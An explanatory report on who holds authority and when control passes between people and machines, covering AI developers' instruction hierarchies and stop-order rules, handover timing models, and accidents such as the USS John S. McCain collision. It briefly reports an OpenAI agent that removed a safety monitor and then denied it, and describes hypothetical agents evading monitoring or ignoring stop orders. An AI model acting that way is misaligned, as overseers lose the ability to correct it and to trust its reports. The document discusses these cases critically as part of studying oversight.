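Blanks and colleagues leave open whether a person can exercise command in advance. An operator might program an aircraft to break a particular rule in a particular emergency and have the regulator approve the response beforehand. A human would then have authority over the action without anyone having to decide at the time. But the pilot in command has the right to break rules because no rulebook covers every emergency, and a programmed exception covers only the emergencies that somebody foresaw. The white paper cites the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which separates control from command and holds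 that "a human is always in command".

### How AI developers rank those who give instructions

Companies that build AI models face a version of the Überlingen problem, because several parties may instruct the same model at once. A company builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions, and a customer then asks for something else. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, settles such conflicts in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) sets out its five levels of authority:

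| Level of the rule | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, through any instruction in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, but neither developers nor users |
| Developer | The developer who builds on the model |
| User | The user, by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline | The user, even implicitly, if the context makes it clear |

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The company aims to put as many rules as possible at the lowest level, so that users have wide discretion. Users therefore have the last word on most of the work, and OpenAI has it on a small number of prohibitions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one and judged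 the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

OpenAI does not want the model to overrule people based on its own view of what is good for them. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that models should follow the chain of command even where some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on social benefit, it would in effect be deciding moral questions for everyone.

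The model still has to work out what the person has decided, as an example in the revised Spec shows. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. The Spec counts both placing the order at once and refusing outright as violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second treats it as final. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait, so that the user has the last word over their own earlier instruction.

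Anthropic's constitution for Claude ranks three kinds of principal by how much trust they receive: Anthropic, then operators (the businesses and developers who build on the model), then users. The order is not strict, because users have some protections that an operator cannot remove. For example, an operator may restrict what Claude helps with, but Claude should still tell users that it cannot help, so that they can look elsewhere. The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on safety on the grounds that current laws and norms make the company responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not because of any special wisdom at Anthropic. Billings makes a similar argument for the pilot's authority.

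Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. At the time, Microsoft had not yet used it in training and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

### When a person orders a stop

The three developers agree most closely on orders to stop. OpenAI's October revision added a root-level principle on human oversight. According to 日本時事新聞, the model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and must obey an order to pause or abandon a task. It may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The principle treats the model's judgement as fallible even when the model is confident. A model that disagrees should raise its concern through a legitimate channel. In the August version,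 OpenAI already told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but did not include a separate principle requiring cooperation.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline an instruction it considers seriously unethical, even one from Anthropic, as a conscientious objector. But if Anthropic gives a genuine instruction to stop or pause, Claude should comply and voice any disagreement, and it should not undermine its legitimate principals' ability to correct or shut it down. Microsoft's draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

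For OpenAI and Anthropic, the model may refuse some orders to act, but the authorised person has the final say on stopping it. This protects people if the model's values have gone wrong, because they could not correct a model that refused to stop. The rule does little harm in most cases, since stopping software is usually safer than letting a faulty program continue. A crew cannot simply stop an aircraft in flight, which is one reason aviation needs more elaborate rules.

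Stopping can still do damage. If the engineer halts the refunds halfway, only some customers will have their money. Under these documents, the coding agent should still stop and tell the engineer which refunds are outstanding, rather than finish the batch first because it expects the engineer to be grateful. An OpenAI model also may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work, as Mowshowitz noticed in the new text. Whether a stop order reaches every subagent in time depends on the coding tool's controls.

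It also matters who counts as authorised. OpenAI's root principle refers to people with authority over the model, and the constitution's firmest wording concerns Anthropic itself. The model should ordinarily obey the engineer's order to stop because the engineer is a user, so the order doesn't depend on either provision. But a stranger who gained access to the conversation could give the same order, and a model that stopped whenever anyone told it to would be easy to sabotage. This would usually do less harm than a model that obeyed every order to act.

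These documents describe the behaviour developers want. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Written rules about who has the last word have little effect if a model can disable the means of enforcing them. A week before the revision, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so.

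### Deciding in name only

A person may keep every formal right described so far and still decide very little. Suppose the coding agent reports that duplicate database records caused the double charges. It offers three ways to remove the records, recommends the second, and says this will fix the fault. The engineer approves the recommendation. If the payment system also sends some charges twice, the engineer has chosen among three incomplete repairs.

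The engineer made the final choice but had only nominal command, because the agent had defined the problem, supplied the options and set the stopping point. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes who carries out a piece of thinking from who governs it. The governing party sets the goal and the standard of success, chooses the next step, decides when to stop and makes the final judgement. A person can hand nearly all the work to an AI system and still govern it, or do most of the work while accepting the system's account of the problem and its standard of success.

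The pilots' associations prefer options to directives, but this gives limited protection here. A pilot who chooses among three diversion airports suggested by an AI system has more freedom than one who receives a single order, yet the best airport may be one the system didn't suggest. The associations partly address this by insisting that pilots understand how the system produces its options. In Hepworth and colleagues' fictional military story, the vehicle also offered its commander three routes, but the commander added a priority and a limit that the vehicle had not proposed.

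Ru's account is a theory with propositions for others to test, and the evidence it draws on is indirect. Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers in 2025 and found that those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. We cannot tell from self-reports whether the workers let the AI make the decision, and the workers may have had good reason to trust it on easy tasks. In a later experiment by Yu and colleagues, a safety interface made people more inclined to check an AI system's answers but did not significantly change how much they intended to rely on them. Participants responded to hypothetical situations, and the effect on whether they opened further sources was not statistically significant.

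Measuring nominal command would require knowing what the person thought before seeing the machine's account. Ru suggests collecting early notes, sketches or hypotheses, then comparing people who receive AI help with people who don't, because some early ideas fade even without it. An engineer could do a simple version of this by writing down the suspected cause, and what would count as a repair, before opening the agent's report. Approving the agent's second option would then mean more, because the engineer could judge it against their own standard.

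## When control should change hands

Knowing who has final authority does not settle when control should change hands. A driver who is entitled to take back the wheel may do so too late, and a car that needs permission to brake may still be waiting for it when it should be braking. Researchers have tried to work out the right moment to transfer control in cars, office software and drones.

### Who starts the transfer

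In *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, Lu and de Winter (2015) sort transfers of control by who starts them and who has control afterwards. They use "control authority" to mean control of steering, speed or both, which is hands-on control rather than command authority.

| Who starts it | Who has control afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | The driver sees that the car has missed an obstacle and takes the wheel |
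| Driver | Car | The driver switches on automated steering and speed control on a quiet motorway |
| Car | Driver | The car detects a crash ahead that it cannot handle and tells the driver to take over |
| Car | Car | The driver has a heart attack and the car takes over |

A party that takes control on its own initiative is usually ready for it, but one that receives control from the other may not be. A driver who switches the automation on has at least been following the traffic until then. When the car hands control to the driver, the driver may have stopped paying attention, and a poor response can cause a serious accident. Most simulator studies of transfers test those from the car to the driver.

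Lu and de Winter would let a car take control without consent only where the person would otherwise be hurt. They also adopt Flemisch and colleagues' requirement that whoever starts a transfer should know what the other party can do at that moment. A driver who turns on the automation in heavy snow needs to know whether its cameras can still detect the lane, and a car needs to detect whether the driver is awake before it hands back control.

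It is easy to decide what the car should do when its driver has a heart attack, but harder when the driver is healthy and only seems to be reacting late.

### When a machine should act without asking

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a car whose driver has not yet braked although the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. The car's computer can either warn the driver and leave the braking to them, or brake by itself. It first checks whether the traffic is unsafe and, if it appears to be, whether the driver is already braking. It steps in only if the driver appears not to be braking, but either check can be wrong.

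In their notation, U means that the traffic really is unsafe and S that it is safe. NA means that the driver really is taking no action. Quotation marks indicate the computer's judgement, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it recognises a real danger, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it sees danger where there is none. P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates an action after a warning. If the danger is real, the driver is not braking and the two checks fail independently of each other, then:

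P(warning prevents the accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

P(braking prevents the accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Since some drivers ignore a warning or respond too late, automatic braking prevents more of these accidents. If the computer never made a mistake, it should always brake.

If the computer is imperfect, false alarms are a reason against having it brake. Both designs have the same probability of a false alarm, P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), but an unnecessary warning annoys the driver and may teach them to distrust the system, whereas unnecessary hard braking can get the car hit from behind.

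Inagaki and Sheridan do not weigh these harms against each other, which would take two more numbers. Let b be the share of moments without driver braking in which the danger is real, and let k be the probability that an unnecessary braking causes a crash as bad as the ones it is meant to prevent. If false warnings cause no crashes, braking without permission is safer when:

b × P("U"|U) × [1 − P(IA|warning)] > (1 − b) × P("U"|S) × k

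The left side counts the crashes that only automatic braking prevents, and the right side counts those it causes. P("NA"|NA) appears on both sides and cancels out.

The answer can easily change, as this invented example shows. Of a million moments in which the driver is not braking, 100 have a real danger ahead. The computer always detects that the driver is not braking and identifies 95% of the dangers. One in a hundred unnecessary brakings causes a crash.

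| Drivers who respond in time to a warning | False-alarm rate | Crashes only braking prevents | Crashes braking causes | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 19 | 10 | Brake |
| 80% | 0.2% | 19 | 20 | Warn |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | Warn |

In this example, if drivers respond to 80% of warnings, braking automatically is better than warning them only while the false-alarm rate is below about 0.19%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, braking is better only when drivers respond to less than about 89% of warnings. The same car could therefore be right to brake for an inattentive driver but only warn an alert one. Real dangers are so rare here that even a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms for every 95 correct ones.

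The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Waiting is less of a problem for automatic braking, which doesn't have to allow time for a human to react.

Inagaki and Sheridan apply the same reasoning to a driver who is about to change lanes in front of a faster vehicle. The computer has to infer the driver's intention, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, so it is more likely to misjudge the driver than when it checks for braking. It can warn the driver, make the steering wheel harder but still possible to turn, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. Ignoring the steering prevents the most collisions, but it also blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong.

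In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a car that blocked their lane changes, even though the simulated computer made no mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

Regulators have also worried that drivers would rely on automatic emergency braking and stop watching the road. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, reports that this is why emergency braking in Japan was at the time designed to soften collisions, not to avoid them. He doubts that drivers would rely on it, because it works only for a few seconds in a rare emergency, which is too short for them to gain anything by doing so. But a driver decides to look at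 a phone before the emergency, and can benefit from doing so for the whole journey. If automatic braking encourages this, dangerous moments with an inattentive driver will become more common. The probability model would not account for this change because it treats the driver's behaviour as fixed.

### Ask, wait, then decide

Office work usually leaves time to ask the person, but the person may not answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Their research group at the University of Southern California used a system of software assistants called Electric Elves every day. Each person had an assistant, called Friday, which had to tell the other attendees whether its user would be on time for a meeting. The user was usually the better judge of this, but might be away from the computer.

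The first version learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided. This helped, but in daily use the assistants still made some serious mistakes:

- One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
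- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, rather than commit to a single transfer. The strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then passes the decision to the agent. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that changes the arrangement with everyone else, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. This has a downside but allows more time, so an agent might ask the human, postpone, ask again and then decide.

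To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each:

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t by whoever then has the right to make it. Q(t) is the expected quality of that party's decision, including the harm it would do if wrong, and W(t) is the cost of having kept the others waiting until then. For "ask, wait until time T, then decide", this becomes:

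EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

Suppose the person is equally likely to answer in any minute and takes five minutes on average. The person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. Scerri and colleagues use a penalty for waiting that grows exponentially, W(t) = ωe^(ωt). With ω set to 0.3 per minute, the penalty is 0.3 at the start, 1.3 after five minutes and 6.0 after ten. The last column gives the results for a person who takes an hour on average.

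| Time limit T | Expected utility, answer takes 5 minutes on average | Expected utility, answer takes an hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (agent decides at once) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 minutes | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 9 minutes | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 15 minutes | 6.3 | −16.9 |

The agent should keep waiting as long as the chance of an answer in the next minute, multiplied by how much better that answer would be, exceeds the extra harm from waiting that minute. For the quick responder, the expected gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 per minute, and the harm from waiting grows that fast after about 8.6 minutes. For the slow responder, the expected gain is 0.1 per minute, and the agent should give up after about 20 seconds. Friday's fixed limit of five minutes would be reasonable in the first case and worse than not asking in the second.

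The group's own average response times were five minutes at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. Scerri and colleagues estimated the other quantities themselves and obtained a similar pattern. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking first and then deciding scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no better than deciding alone.

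Waiting indefinitely is sometimes right. If the chance of an answer each minute stays constant and the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate, each further minute is worth as much as the last, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. While the coding agent that repairs the billing fault waits for the engineer to approve a database change, the company may be charging more customers twice. If the agent has permission to pause the billing run, it can stop the damage from growing and wait for the engineer to decide.

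Ten people used the new version of Electric Elves between June and December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings and repeated none of the four serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. The developers tested the system on their own research group and had no objective way to tell which decisions were best, so the trial shows that the method was workable but not that its timing was optimal.

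Users could also forbid certain actions. Some did not allow their assistant, Friday, to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations. They therefore kept authority over when Friday could decide, even when they left the decisions to it. But users also adapted to Friday, and some came to meetings a minute or two early so that it would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. Friday also posted users' locations on a web page, and *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy and the social norms of an office among the project's main lessons.

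### A rule for unequal rights

Friday could take a decision back from its user when time ran out. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, study a team in which the machine can take control from the person only if both agree. When the machine has control, the person can try to take over alone, or both can agree on a handover. The machine can request a handover but cannot force control on a person who does not respond. Both try to minimise the same total cost, although *Flip Co-op* (2025), an earlier version of the method, also allowed for partly different aims.

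The full rule uses matrices, but its logic fits in one dimension with five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Expected future cost if the human has control from the next step |
| M | Expected future cost if the machine has control from the next step |
| h | Cost of a switch to the human, such as effort and divided attention |
| a | Cost of a switch on the machine's side |
| p | Probability that the human succeeds in taking control alone |

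While the machine has control, there are three options worth comparing:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The machine keeps control | M |
| The human tries to take over alone | pH + (1 − p)M + h |
| Both agree that the human takes over | H + h + a |

For the human, trying to take over alone is at least as good as leaving the machine in control when M − H is at least h/p. An agreed handover is better than trying alone when M − H exceeds a/(1 − p). The human should hand control to the machine when this saves at least h + a.

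In their simulation, Banik and Hovakimyan set h to 0.3 and a to 0.2, and p to 0.7 for the part of the task in which the human is most engaged. Suppose H is 1.5 and M is 2.0. Leaving the machine in control costs 2.0. Trying to take over alone costs 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.3 = 1.95, and an agreed handover costs 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0. The human should therefore try to take over alone. If the machine were doing worse, with M at 2.5, the three costs would be 2.5, 2.1 and 2.0. The human and machine should then agree on a handover, because the expected loss from a failed attempt would exceed the machine's switching cost.

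Comparing the three costs is safer than applying the paper's printed rule, which prescribes an agreed handover whenever its conditions for the other two options fail. If p is 0.3, H is 1.5 and M is 1.9, the rule prescribes a handover with a cost of 2.0, although leaving the machine in control has a cost of only 1.9.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The program standing in for the human made corrections faster than the one standing in for the machine, but with a higher penalty. They averaged the results over 1,000 random starting positions.

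| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The rule's cost is 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which do not match these results. Switching whenever the drone was far off target did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan say this is because that approach ignores the cost of switching and how likely the human is to override.

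The simulation involved no people. Its descent lasts three seconds and includes an average of almost two switches of control, but real drivers often need more than three seconds for a single takeover. The simulation shows that the calculation can find a better schedule when every quantity is known in advance, but it doesn't show that a person could follow that schedule.

### Estimating ability and the cost of a switch

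All three methods depend on how able each party is at the moment and on the drawbacks of switching control. In the braking example, this includes the chance that this driver will respond to this warning. Friday needed figures for how soon its user would answer and how much better the answer would be than its own guess. Designers seldom have such numbers. Inagaki and Sheridan leave them as symbols, Banik and Hovakimyan choose them by hand, and Scerri and colleagues had average response times but only rough guesses about the quality of decisions.

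An experiment with a remotely driven robot suggests that even crude estimates of ability can help. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022), 13 people steered a simulated robot through a disaster site, sharing the driving with an AI system. Either side could take control at any time. In the basic version, the AI system took over when the robot made poor progress towards its goal, on the assumption that whoever received control could do better. When operators left the route to inspect something, the AI system could mistake this for bad driving, and it and the operator would repeatedly take control from each other.

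The improved version used a camera to estimate from head position whether the operator was watching the screen. It also inferred from the robot's path whether the operator was exploring on purpose.

| Average per run | Basic version | With estimates of attention and intention |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts over control | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Switches of control | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

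The operators drove more safely, and their completion time and reported workload did not change significantly. The researchers added both estimates at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. A head turned towards the screen is also weak evidence of ability, since a person can look at the screen without understanding the situation.

Banik and Hovakimyan propose to learn p during use by counting how often the person overrides the machine when they have the opportunity. This count measures how inclined the person is to intervene. But the cost formula already assumes that the person has decided to try, so Banik and Hovakimyan's companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), defines p as the chance that the attempt succeeds. A supervisor who never intervenes because the machine is doing well would receive an estimate near zero, and the rule would treat them as unable to take over.

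The burden of a switch may be even harder to estimate. In the drone simulation, h puts a person's effort on the same scale as an error in altitude, and no experiment supports the conversion between them. For the engineer, the burden would include the time to read what the coding agent has done and work out which records it has already changed. That time grows as the agent works, so a handover that is quick in the first minute may take much longer an hour later.

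Rough figures may still be good enough for some decisions. When Scerri and colleagues varied the costs in Friday's calculations, small changes around their chosen values hardly altered Friday's behaviour, but a small change elsewhere in the range altered it sharply. In the invented braking example, doubling the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% reversed the answer. Designers who have to guess can vary their guesses, see which ones change the decision, and measure those quantities first.

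## How to signal a handover

A well-timed handover can still fail if one party thinks control has moved and the other doesn't. Pilots guard against this with a short script. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends it to all pilots because numerous accidents had happened when two people, most often a student and an instructor, misunderstood who was flying.

### Three sentences in the cockpit

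An instructor who wants the student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends a glance to check that the student has them. To return the controls, the student starts the same exchange and keeps flying until the instructor has said, "I have the flight controls."

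Each part guards against a different mistake:

| Step | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The giver offers control | One pilot lets go or takes hold without telling the other |
| The receiver accepts | The giver lets go although the receiver didn't hear or isn't ready |
| The giver confirms | The receiver can't tell whether the giver heard, and both keep hold of the controls |
| Visual check | Both pilots say the right words, but their hands don't match them |

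In *You have the flight controls*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, an examiner recalls a candidate who took her feet off the brakes and blurted out "Your controls!" while the engine was still pulling the aircraft forward. She let go before the examiner had accepted control, and the examiner braked just in time to avoid a row of parked aircraft.

The FAA also tells instructors to take the controls when necessary, without waiting for an offer, and to announce it calmly. The announcement matters because an anxious student can be very strong, and an instructor who has to wrestle for the controls may not fully control the aircraft.

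The script establishes who is flying, but it doesn't ensure that person will react when needed. AOPA describes an accident in which an instructor and a private pilot both noticed that they were too low on approach. The instructor expected the private pilot to add power and said nothing. The private pilot did not react, and the aircraft hit a bank of earth short of the runway.

### The same exchange between two programs

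Two programs can use the same script of offer, acceptance and confirmation. Suppose the subagent correcting the billing database has to pass the job to a second subagent over a network that sometimes loses messages. Like the student pilot, the first subagent keeps working until it receives an acceptance. The designer still has to decide whether the second subagent should start as soon as it has sent its acceptance or wait for the confirmation.

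| Lost message | If the receiver starts on accepting | If the receiver waits for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Only the giver works | Only the giver works |
| Acceptance | Both work | Only the giver works |
| Confirmation | Only the receiver works | Nobody works |

If the receiver waits for confirmation before taking control, the two parties won't be in control at once, but there may be a moment when nobody is. In an aircraft or a car, having nobody in control is usually worse than having two parties in control, so the receiver should take control as soon as it accepts the handover. When subagents handle refunds, having two in control is worse, so the second subagent should wait for confirmation.

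To cope with lost messages, the giver can resend its offer until it gets an answer, and the receiver can resend its acceptance until it gets a confirmation. Each handover then needs its own number, so that neither program treats a repeat as a new handover. If each message independently had a 1% chance of getting lost, five copies of a message would all be lost only once in ten billion times. But losses are often not independent, and a broken connection can lose every copy.

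A longer exchange cannot make both sides certain either. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after a story about two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. To see why, suppose that some finite exchange guaranteed agreement whichever messages got lost, and take the shortest one that does. The sender of the last message never learns whether it arrived, so the sender must act the same way in either case. The receiver must then do the same, or the two could disagree. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would work equally well, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

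Designers can instead make the remaining uncertainty harmless by choosing in advance a default holder, the party that has control whenever an exchange doesn't finish. For the student pilot returning the controls, the default holder is the student. For a drone that loses its radio link, it can be the autopilot, which flies a preset route until the link returns.

The default holder also has to know when to take over. If the first subagent sends its confirmation and then hears nothing, the second may have stopped, or it may be working normally but out of contact. The first should take the job back if the second has stopped, but doing so while the second is still working would duplicate the refunds.

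### Leases and numbered tokens

With a lease, a separate program called the coordinator grants control for a fixed period, such as 60 seconds, and the holder must keep renewing it. If a renewal fails, the holder must stop when the period ends, and control goes to the default holder. Both sides can tell from the clock that the lease has ended, so neither needs a message.

Since two clocks never run at exactly the same speed, the coordinator should wait slightly longer than the holder. If the holder counts 60 seconds from when it asked for the lease, and the coordinator counts 61 seconds from when it granted it, the holder will stop first unless its clock runs more than about 1.6% slower than the coordinator's. A longer lease makes it less likely that a brief network problem will take control from a holder that is working well, but it also means that a crashed holder blocks everybody else for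 longer.

A holder may stop on time and still cause trouble, because a command it sent earlier can arrive late. Numbered tokens prevent this. The coordinator attaches a number to every lease, higher than the one before, and the holder includes that number in each command:

1. The first subagent receives a lease with the number 33.
2. It sends the database a correction marked 33, which gets stuck in the network.
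3. Its lease runs out, and the coordinator gives the second subagent a lease with the number 34.
4. The second subagent sends a command marked 34, and the database stores 34 as the highest number it has received.
5. The old correction finally arrives, and the database rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

The same check stops a program that freezes just after confirming that its lease is valid and resumes a minute later. An engineer can also use it to take over. Once the coordinator gives the engineer number 35 and the database stores it, the database rejects commands from both subagents.

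Tokens have two limitations. The database will accept the old correction if it arrives before any command marked 34, so the second subagent should register its number with the database before it reads which corrections are outstanding. Tokens also protect only systems that check the numbers, so a bank that ignores them will pay a refund even when the request arrives late.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

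In August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was about to overtake a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn. The crew could steer the ship from five stations. The helmsman was at the wheel on the bridge. From the "lee helm" station beside him, a sailor could both steer and control the throttles. Another station, aft steering, was at the back of the ship. This timeline combines *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, with the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

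| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:36 | The captain orders the steering into "backup manual" mode. The helmsman steers and also works the throttles. |
| 05:19 | The captain sees the helmsman struggling to do both and orders the lee helmsman to take the throttles. |
| 05:20 | The crew begin to move the throttles to the lee helm. Steering moves there too, and nobody notices. |
| 05:21 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering. The ship is turning left. |
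| 05:22 | The captain orders the ship to slow to 10 knots, then to 5. The lee helmsman slows only the left propeller shaft. |
| 05:23 | Aft steering has control. The helmsman takes it back about 15 seconds later, and aft steering then takes it again. |
| Just before 05:24 | The tanker's bow hits the destroyer's left side. |

The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

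The steering worked throughout, but the helmsman didn't know which station controlled it. The Diplomat (2017) reports that the crew moved control between three stations five times in about two minutes. Nobody on the bridge realised that the helmsman could simply have taken it back at the wheel.

In the normal, computer-assisted mode, two people at different stations had to act to complete a transfer (The Maritime Executive, *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision*, 2019). In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it. The Navy's investigators wrote that "the offer of control existed at all the other control stations" (quoted in Paradies, 2017). In the three-step exchange, this means that every other station always had an offer of control and could accept it alone, without confirmation.

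The NTSB called this a "unilateral transfer of steering control" and listed the mode that allowed it as a contributing factor. It is still unclear who made the transfer. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a detailed summary of the NTSB's analysis, both the lee helmsman and a petty officer helping with the change told investigators they had meant to move only the throttles.

A spoken exchange might not have prevented the confusion. The lee helmsman could have truthfully announced "I have the throttles", and the helmsman would still have believed he had the steering. Requiring two people to act gives better protection here, because the helmsman would have had to take part in giving up the steering and could have objected.

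The captain chose the less protected mode because the new steering system had produced many false alarms and he had grown to distrust it, according to gCaptain. He told the NTSB that backup manual mode gave a more direct connection between the controls and the steering, and that captains of other ships preferred it too. One-sided transfers are also legitimate when a fire or an attack disables the bridge, because aft steering then has to take over without asking. WorkBoat reports that the NTSB's remedy was to keep ships in the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

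The NTSB put the main blame on the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. Soule gives several examples. Sailors could qualify for these stations without showing they knew how to transfer control between them, and the ship's written procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another. The lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with a different system. The emergency procedure called for the helmsman to press an override button, but he wrongly thought it would send the steering aft. The decision to rearrange the controls while other ships were nearby also made an accident more likely.

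A better-trained crew might have recovered. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports the NTSB's estimate that the destroyer could still have cleared the tanker's bow until about 30 seconds before the impact. The loose transfer rules started the confusion, but the crew had nearly three minutes to work out what had happened after the report of lost steering.

### What the new holder inherits

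The destroyer turned partly because of confusion over who was steering, and partly because of changes to the rudder and throttles. The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to stay on course. When the steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship drifted left. The throttles were also no longer linked, so when the lee helmsman slowed the left shaft, the right one kept driving the ship at 20 knots for another 68 seconds and pushed it further left.

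The last transfer to aft steering made this worse, because the first rudder setting there, 33 degrees to the left, turned the ship towards the tanker. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau describes this as a test of the steering. The US Naval Safety Command says the controls were already set that way and the sailor who took over did not know it.

A crash near Nogales, Arizona, isolates this problem, since nobody was confused about who had control. In April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, from a ground station with two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and an agent worked the camera from the other. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft:

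| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Shuts off the fuel | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow | Narrows the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot moved to the other seat and switched control to the console there. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which included matching the levers before the switch. The log shows the lever in the stop position one second after the transfer and an engine warning three seconds later.

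The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and he decided to rely on the default holder, the autopilot. A technician cut the radio link on purpose to trigger the aircraft's preset routine of climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a fixed course until contact returned. But the aircraft could not climb without an engine, and it sank below the reach of the ground station's radio. It had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power, and the automatic engine restart could not work without that link. The aircraft crashed in the desert without hurting anyone. The autopilot was a reasonable default holder for a lost radio link, but the fuel was already shut off when it took over.

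The NTSB named two causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. The pilot had only 27 hours on this model, and the training records showed no specific instruction in switching consoles. The alarm didn't help much because every warning used the same tone, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had been lost.

A console could check the levers automatically and block the transfer until they match. Industrial control engineers go further with a method called bumpless transfer, in which the incoming controller first adopts the outgoing one's current setting, so nothing changes when control switches. On the destroyer, this would have kept the rudder slightly to the right until somebody deliberately moved it.

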